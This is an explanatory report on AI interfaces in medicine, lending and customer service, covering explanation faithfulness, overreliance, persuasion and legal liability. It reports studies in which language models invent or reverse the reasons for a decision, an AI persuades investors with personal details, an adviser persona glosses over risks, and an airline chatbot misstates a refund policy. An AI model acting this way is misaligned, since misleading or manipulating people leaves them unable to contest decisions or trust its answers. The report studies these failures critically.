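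The state should also set an acceptable rate of serious errors for each group of drugs before the results arrive. A wrong renewal of vitamin D rarely does much damage, so that part of the list could move to the next stage early. If the state would tolerate one serious error in 1,000 for blood thinners, it would need about 3,000 error-free reviews of blood thinners alone, 12 times the number of patients in phase one. If that is impractical, doctors can keep approving those renewals.

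The acceptable rate of serious errors should take account of how often they occur in ordinary renewals. The Office notes that a covering doctor often approves requests from a queue, with little individual review. If doctors working this way made serious errors in 1% of renewals, holding the AI to 0.1% could deny patients a safer service. Nobody has measured the doctors' error rate in the pilot. A trial could randomly assign patients to the AI or to their usual clinic, follow both groups for several months, and compare harm and how many people kept taking their medicine. The state's slides mention clinical trials as one possible basis for permanent rules.

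The state can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot, but Schedule B has no rule for returning the AI to an earlier phase. A serious harm would be an obvious trigger. If the AI makes one serious error in 250 cases instead of none, the highest plausible rate of serious errors rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. That is enough reason for doctors to resume approving prescriptions for that kind of drug during an investigation, even though it doesn't prove that the AI has become unsafe.

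A system should also return to an earlier stage when its AI is changed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because doctors had found many escalations overly cautious. The state, however, has called overcaution "appropriate and welcome", TechTarget reports. A retuned AI would approve borderline cases that the earlier version sent to doctors, so the earlier version's record would be least informative about those cases. Doctronic could first run the new version on its logged cases to see which decisions change. Doctors could then approve the new kinds of renewal beforehand, so the whole pilot would not have to start again.

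Monthly sampling is unlikely to reveal a small deterioration. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes serious errors in 0.24% of them, a 10% sample will include one about every four months. If the rate rose tenfold, the first month's sample would have a 91% chance of including at least one error, though the doctor would still have to recognise it. Checking more renewals of the riskier drugs, and watching for a rise in the cases that pharmacists send back, should reveal problems sooner.

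Returning to full review also requires enough doctors. Suppose the service grows to 10,000 renewals a month while its doctors check 1,000 of them. If the AI goes back to phase one, the doctors have ten times as many renewals to review, and patients may run out of medicine while they wait. The state could require Doctronic to keep extra doctors on call, or to limit renewals to the number its doctors could handle under full review.

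## Can the interface explain a decision it did not make?

When the lender refuses an applicant, she will probably ask the chat assistant why. The assistant is a language model, and it can't see the calculations of the separate model that scored her. If it receives only the score, it has to guess from general knowledge of lending. It might cite her income or her debts, and she couldn't tell that it was guessing. To give a better answer, the assistant needs a record of what drove the score and has to report it accurately.

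*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect the process that produced the model's output, from plausible ones, which seem coherent and understandable to people. An explanation can be both, but a persuasive one that doesn't match the model may give people unjustified confidence in the model or hide its failures. Language models easily write plausible text, so a convincing answer from the assistant is very weak evidence that the answer is true.

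### How software divides a score into reasons

The usual way to explain a prediction made from a table of inputs is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result. The most popular method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members.

The invented lender's cut-off is a 20% chance of default, and the model's average prediction is 12%. For another applicant, income lowers the prediction by 2 percentage points, a short credit history adds 6 and a missed payment adds 9. The total is 25%, so the model proposes a refusal.

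To get these numbers, the software starts from the average prediction and reveals the applicant's details one at a time, noting how far each one moves the prediction. A detail's effect can depend on what the model already knows, so the software averages the effect over every possible order. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

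φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input *i*, *n* is the number of inputs, and *f*(S) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*, and the second is the change in the prediction when *i* is added.

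The values always add up to the difference between the average prediction and the final one. In any order, the steps lead from 12% to 25%, so their averages must add up to the same 13 percentage points. The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since 18 inputs have 262,144 possible sets, but a faster method gives exact values for models built from decision trees.

### Why removing a reason may not remove its points

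It is tempting to subtract. If the missed payment added 9 points, an applicant without it should score 16% and get her loan. But this works only if the missed payment has the same effect whatever else is in the file. Suppose the default model treats a missed payment and a short history as overlapping signs of an unreliable borrower. With this applicant's income, its predictions might be:

| Credit record | Predicted chance of default |
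|---|---|
| Long history, no missed payment | 10% |
| Short history, no missed payment | 21% |
| Long history, one missed payment | 24% |
| Short history, one missed payment | 25% |

If the software reveals the missed payment before the short history, the prediction rises by 14 points, from 10% to 24%. If it reveals the short history first, the missed payment adds only 4 points, from 21% to 25%, so its average contribution is 9 points. The short history adds 11 points if revealed first and 1 if revealed second, which averages 6. These are the same Shapley values as before, but if an applicant gets the missed payment removed from her record, the prediction falls only to 21%, and the model still proposes a refusal.

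The table assumes that a typical applicant has a long history and a clean record. In real data, the starting point is an average over people with all sorts of records, so a Shapley value compares the applicant with that mixture rather than with someone who has never missed a payment. This is a second reason subtraction can mislead. These numbers also describe only the model's behaviour, which may rest on a coincidence in old loan records, so they don't show that missing a payment makes anyone more likely to default.

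### What can go wrong in the telling

A faithful summary for this applicant would be short: the main reasons were a missed payment and then a short credit history, while her income counted slightly in her favour. An equally fluent summary could mislead her in several ways:

- It could drop the missed payment and mention only the short history. If the missed payment was her bank's mistake, she would not know to report it.
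- It could put the short history first, so that she decides to wait a few years instead of calling the bank.
- It could reverse the effect of her income and tell her that she earns too little.
- It could invent a reason, such as a recent change of job.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how often this happens. They trained models to predict outcomes such as bad credit risk and failing a bar exam, and sampled 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets. Five language models then wrote explanations of up to 250 words, using the person's details, typical values among accepted applicants, and the three inputs with the largest Shapley values. The last column of the table is a rough estimate from their results that assumes errors about the three inputs are independent.

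| Language model | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct | Explanations with a reversed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | about 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | about 16% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | about 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | about 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | about 64% |

Errors probably cluster in the same explanations, so the true shares in the last column should be somewhat lower. Stronger models have appeared since, and accuracy broadly rose with price. But an operator that answers thousands of customers a day has an incentive to pick a cheap model, and the cheap models in this test often reversed reasons.

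The mistakes followed a pattern. When an explanation got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German credit data, which dates from the 1970s, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never correctly described this effect or two similarly surprising ones. It gave the effect a reader would expect instead, which made the explanation more plausible but less faithful. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods".

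When nothing in the data seemed to justify the result, some models made up a reason. Students who had never failed a class read that their records showed past challenges. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

In the employment data, these errors were more common for women. GPT-4o mini correctly described whether the most important input raised or lowered the prediction for 70% of men but only 37% of women. It kept treating one to five years of experience as a drawback when the prediction model counted it as an advantage, and more women than men had that much experience. Hiding people's sex from the language model would not have fixed this, because the error came from how it interpreted years of experience.

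The two most accurate models had no such gaps in faithfulness, but accuracy did not guarantee equally full explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the race of rejected law school applicants, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part. The disclaimer was true, but it took up space in the explanation, and non-white applicants' explanations covered about 15% of the less important inputs, compared with 28% when the researchers withheld race. The lender can avoid this problem by not sending such details to the assistant.

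### Checking the story before the customer reads it

An operator can catch many of these errors by comparing the explanation with the attribution list. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) reports a test on 100 explanations, deliberately chosen as the worst of four batches. About 30 contained at least one error. A language model read each explanation and extracted the rank, direction and value it gave for every input. Ordinary code compared these with the Shapley list, and the language model rewrote any explanation that did not match. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty explanations fell to six after one round of rewriting and three after a second.

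When He and Martens added a step to make the text flow better, accuracy about the order of importance fell on four of the five datasets. This suggests checking the explanation after any editing for style. The check compares the text only with the attribution list, so if the list covers four inputs out of 18, the explanation can pass and still leave out a fifth that mattered.

The narratives do have an advantage over raw numbers. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that narratives scored 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect what people need, compared with 0.56 for Shapley values alone. The inputs mentioned in the narratives accounted for about 94% of the total attribution. An applicant is unlikely to understand "+0.09", so it is worth putting into words if the lender can keep the explanation accurate.

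Uncertainty is harder to translate than reasons. Two applicants may both have a predicted risk of 25%, but one resembles thousands of past borrowers and the other hardly any, which makes the second estimate less certain. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether language models can put this difference into words. They gave nine models sets of simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. For each set, a model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. A perfect score of 1 meant that the model used every phrase and consistently chose stronger ones as the numbers rose.

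GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but only 0.37 on certainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the exact figures, rather than having them work these out, did not help. The certainty scores depend on how uncertainty is measured. GPT-5.4's rose to 0.57 when the researchers used the spread of the predictions. Even so, the lender would be safer choosing the wording itself, with a fixed phrase for each range, than leaving it to the assistant.

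Even an accurate explanation can make a bad prediction look sensible. Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of human readers to judge forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Well-written explanations did not make the judges more accurate on any of five tasks. When the forecasting model received abnormal inputs, the explanations seemed to make the judges worse at noticing that its forecasts were unreliable. People may react differently, but the lender faces a similar risk. If the assistant entered the wrong income, the software will still produce a neat list of reasons for the resulting score.

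### Explaining without a list of weights

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For the applicant with the missed payment, the software can rerun the default model with altered details. A clean record gives a predicted default risk of 21% and a long history gives 24%, so neither would be enough alone, but both together give 10%. This answers her practical question better than the Shapley values do, and the lender can check it by running the model once more.

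But the software has to choose which change to show her, and there may be hundreds. It might find that a much higher income would also have worked, or a smaller loan if the model takes the amount into account. Building a longer credit history takes years, and by then the lender may have retrained the model or changed its limit. The explanation is true of the model that scored her, and the lender shouldn't present it as a promise about her next application. It can also leave out the main reason for the refusal if a lesser change would have been enough to reverse it.

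The lender could instead use a model simple enough to read directly. In a points system, every applicant might start at 12, lose 2 for a good income, and gain 6 for a short history and 9 for a missed payment. The points are the model, so removing the missed payment lowers the score by exactly 9, from 25 to 16. The assistant could still misreport the points, but nobody would need a second method to estimate them. This model may be less accurate because a simple sum can't treat the missed payment and the short history as overlapping, as the default model does, unless someone adds a rule for the combination. The lender should measure how much accuracy it would lose before assuming that it needs the more complicated model.

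Customers may not understand a model even when it is readable. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, tested a chatbot that uses fixed rules to rank and recommend laptops. Users could open a page showing the exact penalty each laptop had received for price, storage and other features. Four of the seven participants found the explanation hard to interpret, and the researchers rated this the most serious problem in the study. One participant wanted to know why the price penalty was 34%, and was confused that a laptop had lost points over storage, which they had never asked for. The study was small and the stakes were low, but an applicant who had been refused would probably find a table of penalties no easier to interpret.

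### What the law asks for

European law now requires more than a plausible explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The company cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

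The ruling concerns Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the company's explanation implied a different result from the actual assessment, the company had to explain the difference. A clear summary that gave the wrong reasons would therefore seem to fall short of the requirement.

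The Court also suggested that the Austrian judges could accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude such information as a general rule, as Austrian law did.

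The judgment still applies while the EU negotiates amendments to the GDPR. It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. After the SCHUFA ruling, the credit officer's signature may not stop a refusal from counting as solely automated, but a real review probably would.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes some of this gap. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most used for credit scoring, even if a person has the final say. The affected person can ask that organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The lender would have to give her this explanation itself, even if another company had built the default model.

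It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the amended Act does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. But the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. An applicant could reply that lawmakers explicitly postponed other duties but not this one. A court may have to decide if someone brings a case before December 2027.

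American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It may not simply state that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

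The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining faithfulness. The reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored, and they must include every principal one. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Replacing odd reasons with expected ones, as GPT-4o mini tends to do, would break this rule. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

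The commentary also shows that the "principal" reasons depend on whom the applicant is compared with. A lender with a points system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can produce different lists. Shapley values require the same choice, and a different comparison group can change both the size and the order of the reasons. The lender should fix the group in advance, so that it can't later pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons.

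### Does contesting a refusal require a true account of the model?

A refused applicant may care little about how the default model works and mainly want the decision changed. On this view, the lender should focus on showing her which facts it used, letting her correct or add to them, and putting her in touch with someone who can reverse the refusal. She can point out that her bank made a mistake without seeing a Shapley value. The Court's reasoning partly supports this view, because the Court treats contesting the decision as the main purpose of an explanation and doesn't accept a bare formula as one.

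But she can only contest reasons she knows about. The woman in the Austrian case learned that her credit was apparently good, which gave her nothing to correct. Our applicant would be in a similar position if the assistant cited her short history and left out the missed payment, and she might write a careful appeal about the wrong thing. Giving her all 18 inputs without indicating which mattered would be more honest, but she could easily overlook the one that led to her rejection.

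How much she needs to know depends on her objection. If the lender has the wrong income on file, seeing the inputs is enough. If the record is accurate but misleading, as with the frozen bank account, she also has to know that late payments counted heavily, or she may not think to explain them. If she believes that the model treats young people or recent immigrants unfairly by penalising short histories, even a perfect explanation of her own case won't settle it. That would require comparing results across many applicants, which a regulator or court with access to the model is much better placed to do than she is.

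The reply therefore seems right, but the true account can be much shorter than a description of the model. For most appeals, it consists of the inputs, which few counted most, and what the model predicts after a disputed input is corrected. Ordinary software can produce this. The lender could present it in fixed sentences that the assistant may not change, and let the assistant explain terms and answer general questions. If an applicant successfully disputes the missed payment, someone should also tell her that her corrected score is 21%, so she needs another argument to get the loan.

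Another limit of Shapley values is that they explain the default model's score but not why the credit officer confirmed the refusal. If she confirmed it because a payslip didn't match the stated income, an explanation based on the Shapley values would describe the model accurately but give the wrong reason for the decision. The lender can prevent this by having the officer record her reason when she signs and by sending it to the assistant along with the model's reasons. If her only reason was the score, she should record that, even though it would help the applicant argue that the model had made the decision.

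## Do people trust the interface or the system behind it?

People mostly judge the interface, because it is the part they can observe. When the lender refuses our applicant, she can tell whether the assistant was quick, polite and clear, but she doesn't know how often the model that predicts defaults is right. Whether she accepts the refusal, appeals or asks for a smaller loan may therefore depend on qualities that have little to do with the prediction.

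### Competent, or on the customer's side?

A customer can trust a service to be competent without trusting it to serve her interests. The lender's model may predict defaults very well, but the lender uses it to protect its own money. If the assistant recommends a six-year loan, the applicant could reasonably accept its figures and still wonder whether the longer term benefits her or the lender.

Surveys only roughly separate trust in the interface from trust in the system behind it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked people whether an AI adviser seemed reliable and capable (performance trust) and whether it seemed ethical and sincere (moral trust). A high moral score doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because an assistant can sound sincere while following an instruction to promote a lender's most profitable loan.

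What people say about a system can also differ from what they do with its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people completed quizzes, summaries and trip plans with a language model whose answers contained planted errors. Some of those who relied heavily on the model hesitated over a false answer, asked it a follow-up question and then accepted the answer anyway. Our applicant could do the same if she doubts the reason given for refusing her but can only ask the assistant about it.

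### What a fluent answer reveals

Most of what a customer notices in a chat is evidence about the interface.

| What the customer notices | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fast, fluent reply | The language model writes well | Whether the prediction is right |
| Details about her job and income | The assistant has her file | Whether it sent those details to the default model correctly |
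| A correct account balance | The assistant can look up records | Whether the lender's predictions are as dependable as its records |
| A long list of reasons | The assistant can write an explanation | Whether those reasons drove the score |
| Confident wording | How the developer trained or instructed the language model | How certain the default model's estimate is |

People find it hard to judge accuracy from such signs even when only one model is involved. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely language models' answers were to be correct. People who read the models' ordinary explanations would put more confidence in a correct answer than an incorrect one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct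 answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models studied, such as GPT-3.5, are old, and newer ones may express doubt better. But developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) points out that people prefer answers that sound more certain. It also cites research linking a more human manner in models to greater reliance on them.

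Using a separate expert model adds another gap, because the language model's confidence is about its own sentence. Its confidence that "your application was refused" is correct can be close to 100%, because the refusal is in the record it received, while the applicant's score from the default model is barely above the cut-off. Even if the interface expressed its own confidence perfectly, the applicant would learn little about the default model's.

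### Five ways to present the same loan model

A lending experiment shows how much presentation can change people's reliance on an AI when its predictions stay the same. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to act as credit officers. Each participant read ten loan applications, with eleven facts about each applicant. For each application, they decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right on 70% of the applications.

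The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 61 or 62. One group saw only the prediction. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and the smallest change that would reverse the result. The other three groups got the same explanations through a chat:

- a scripted chat, in which people chose questions from buttons and menus
- a scripted chat that also prompted people to compare their own reasons with the model's
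- a free conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4

The table's second column covers applications that the participant first got wrong and the AI got right. The third column covers the reverse.

| Group | Switched to the AI's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
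| Scripted chat with prompts | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. The language-model chat had the largest effect, significantly larger than the dashboard's. Only the scripted chat significantly increased the share of people's errors that the AI corrected. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

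In their abstract, He and colleagues write that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either. People with the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the prediction. People whose chat used a language model were significantly less accurate than the other groups with explanations about which facts most influenced the AI's predictions.

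The language-model group also reported slightly less trust than those groups, although the difference wasn't significant. A lender that relied on a trust survey could therefore miss the interface that caused the most overreliance. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The chat also took effort. The language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those who saw only the prediction.

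Each person's score for keeping correct answers depends on very few cases, since the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up they had not preregistered. The participants were not trained credit officers, who might defend their own judgements better. Still, a lender planning to give its officers a chat assistant should first test how often they keep a correct answer when the model is wrong.

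### Advice that fits the customer

An interface can adapt its manner to the customer or use facts about her life in its argument. Rahman and colleagues tested these separately with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

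The AI matched its tone to the personality of half the participants. For an independently chosen half, it tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household or values, which the researchers call context-based personalisation. The evidence about the companies was the same in all groups.

| | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments tied to the person's life | 35.0% | 59.2% |
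| Tone matched to personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

Tying arguments to people's lives also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. The effect of matched tone was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. That doesn't show tone has no effect, partly because participants noticed it much less than the personal arguments.

Neither performance trust nor moral trust changed significantly when the AI used personal arguments. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 5.05 with personal arguments and 4.98 without them, while performance trust averaged 5.41 with them and 5.25 without. Participants reported feeling more influenced by the personal arguments, so they seem to have recognised the effect without resisting it. Those whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's thought its advice less correct, but still moved about the same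 share of the way towards its ranking as other participants did.

The experiment can't show that anyone made a worse choice, because all three companies were defensible investments and nobody risked money. Personalisation also had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company. But a lender's assistant already has the personal details this technique needs. It could argue for the six-year loan by mentioning the applicant's rent and her children, and she might agree without trusting it any more.

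Rahman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment as showing that people felt more emotional trust in an adviser persona that gave worse advice, but the original evidence is weaker than this suggests. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 31 people acted as investors with assigned preferences. Each discussed shares with an extroverted AI adviser and a conscientious one, then ranked the shares. The correlation between their rankings and an expert's averaged 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The paper reports no test of whether that difference could be due to chance.

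Participants rated emotional trust by how content they felt relying on the adviser. The two personas scored almost the same across the whole group (5.15 and 5.04 out of 7). The extroverted persona scored significantly higher (5.24 against 4.71) only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded well. There is stronger evidence that participants overall were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although they did not rate its knowledge significantly higher.

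The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, so its personality changed the content of the advice as well as the tone. Rahman and colleagues kept the evidence and recommendation fixed, which may be why they found no clear effect of tone. An operator that gives its assistant a cheerful persona should check whether the assistant still mentions fees and risks.

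In a companion experiment with 29 people, Takayanagi and colleagues compared an adviser that used the investor's preferences with one that did not. Participants' rankings of the shares had a correlation of 0.31 with the expert's ranking when they used the first adviser and 0.11 when they used the second, but they trusted the two about equally. When the first adviser had recorded the preferences badly, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to rank the shares in the wrong order. The language model was small, and a current one would probably record preferences better, but customers may be no better at noticing when it fails.

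### After the first visible mistake

People can also rely too little on a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a forecasting model make predictions became less willing to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

This reaction would double the credit officer's error rate. The default model is wrong on one file in ten, so she has a 65% chance of seeing at least one error in her first ten files. If she then ignores the model and uses her own judgement, which is right on 80% of files, she will be wrong on two files in ten.

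A strong reaction to one error is more reasonable when someone knows nothing else about the system. Suppose a customer thinks a system's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. If its first answer is wrong, she should think there is an 80% chance that the lower figure is correct. If she already knows that it got 900 of its last 1,000 cases right, one more error should hardly change her mind. An operator can therefore make people less likely to abandon a good system by publishing its record before they see it fail.

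Customers mainly see the interface's mistakes. A loan applicant may dismiss a sound prediction because the assistant got her employer wrong. But if she is refused a loan because the model overestimated her risk of default, she has no clear way to discover the error.

Warning people that an answer might be wrong may not protect the system's reputation. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI. They expected to forgive an error if the system had reported low confidence, but one said that after a confident error he "would probably not use AI again". In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers added confidence labels, percentages or sources to example answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. These slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether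 the answer was right.

### Saying how sure the system is

Stated uncertainty is useful only if it helps people tell good answers from bad ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. In another study, which Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

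A general warning has the same weakness. Suppose the lender refuses 100 people and ten of the refusals are wrong. If it tells all of them that AI can make mistakes, and 20 ask for a review regardless of their case, the reviews will cover about two of the errors. Suppose also that 40 of the refusals are borderline and include nearly nine of the errors. If the lender warns only those 40 people and half ask for a review, the same number of reviews will cover four or five errors. Targeting the warning this way works only if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to where it makes mistakes.

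Steyvers and colleagues selected responses in which a model's wording matched its internal confidence. People were better at judging the model's accuracy in these cases, but their own answers did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Similarly, telling the lender's applicant that the estimate is uncertain helps only if she can supply a missing fact or reach someone who knows more.

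People can also misread numbers. Warren and colleagues' interviewees differed on whether a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. If the lender tells an applicant that her result is "25%", she may think the model is only 25% sure, when the figure means that one in four similar borrowers would default. The lender should instead say, "We estimate that 25 in 100 borrowers like you would not repay, and our limit is 20."

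Showing sources doesn't avoid the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Checking also takes time. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

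A track record may work better than a statement of confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also describes a study in which a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. But the record has to be for the same task. If the assistant answers 30 account questions for every loan decision and gets 99% of the account questions right, the lender could truthfully advertise the whole service as nearly 99% accurate, even though the default model is wrong 10% of the time. The lender should publish separate figures for each task. For loan refusals, where it can't measure accuracy directly, it could report how many an independent review overturned.

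Measures that make users think more, such as having them decide before seeing the AI's advice, can also be unpopular. In one study that Rahman and colleagues cite, users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An operator that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore reject the safest design.

### Saying who is answering

The lender could also label the source of each part of an answer. A message might state that the account record lists two late payments, that the lending model estimated a 25% chance of default, and that a credit officer confirmed the refusal on a given date. The applicant would then know whether to correct the record, question the estimate or ask the officer to reconsider. None of the experiments above tested labels like these. Mentioning the officer could mislead the applicant if the officer had only clicked a button,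 so the message should state what the officer checked.

Customers who can see what the assistant has done have less need to trust its description. The assistant in Dizon and colleagues' website experiment opened the relevant page after changing something so that users could check the result. The researchers did not test whether this helped users catch more errors. A lender could show the applicant the income, debts and late payments that the assistant is about to send to the default model, and ask her to confirm them.

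Some people will approve a draft even when it differs from what they asked for. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested an assistant that wrote a letter of suspension instead of the requested cancellation. Of the people who received the substituted letter, 75.0% sent it. Many may have changed their minds, but 11 of those who sent it still gave cancellation as their final intention. The lender's confirmation screen should therefore highlight anything that differs from what the customer typed.

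Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a more basic disclosure. Developers must design systems that interact directly with people to tell them, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A lender that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name can count as the developer. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems left it in place.

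This gives people information that they may want for its own sake, but it probably does little to improve reliance. Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments in which disclosure failed to remove AI's influence:

- Telling people that a language model had tailored a message to their personality did not eliminate its persuasive effect.
- Labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their influence, even among people who believed the label.
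- Warning people about a biased AI writing assistant did not eliminate its effect on their attitudes.

In one study, radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI. The label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

Article 50 of the AI Act concerns only the system that talks to the customer. An assistant can comply by introducing itself as an AI, without mentioning that a different model scored the application. The GDPR already requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated. Article 26 of the AI Act goes further for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. From 2 December 2027, lenders will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system, even if it only assists an officer.

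## Who is legally answerable for what the interface says?

Courts have mostly held the operator responsible when an AI gives customers a wrong answer. Examples include a Canadian ruling about an airline and two German rulings, one about a beauty clinic and one about a search engine. Telling customers that they are talking to an AI doesn't settle who is liable. All three rulings concern false statements of a kind that the operator could have checked, so they are a better guide to liability for the interface than for the expert model behind it.

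### The airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund within the week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

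Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated it as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed.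 Rivers ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

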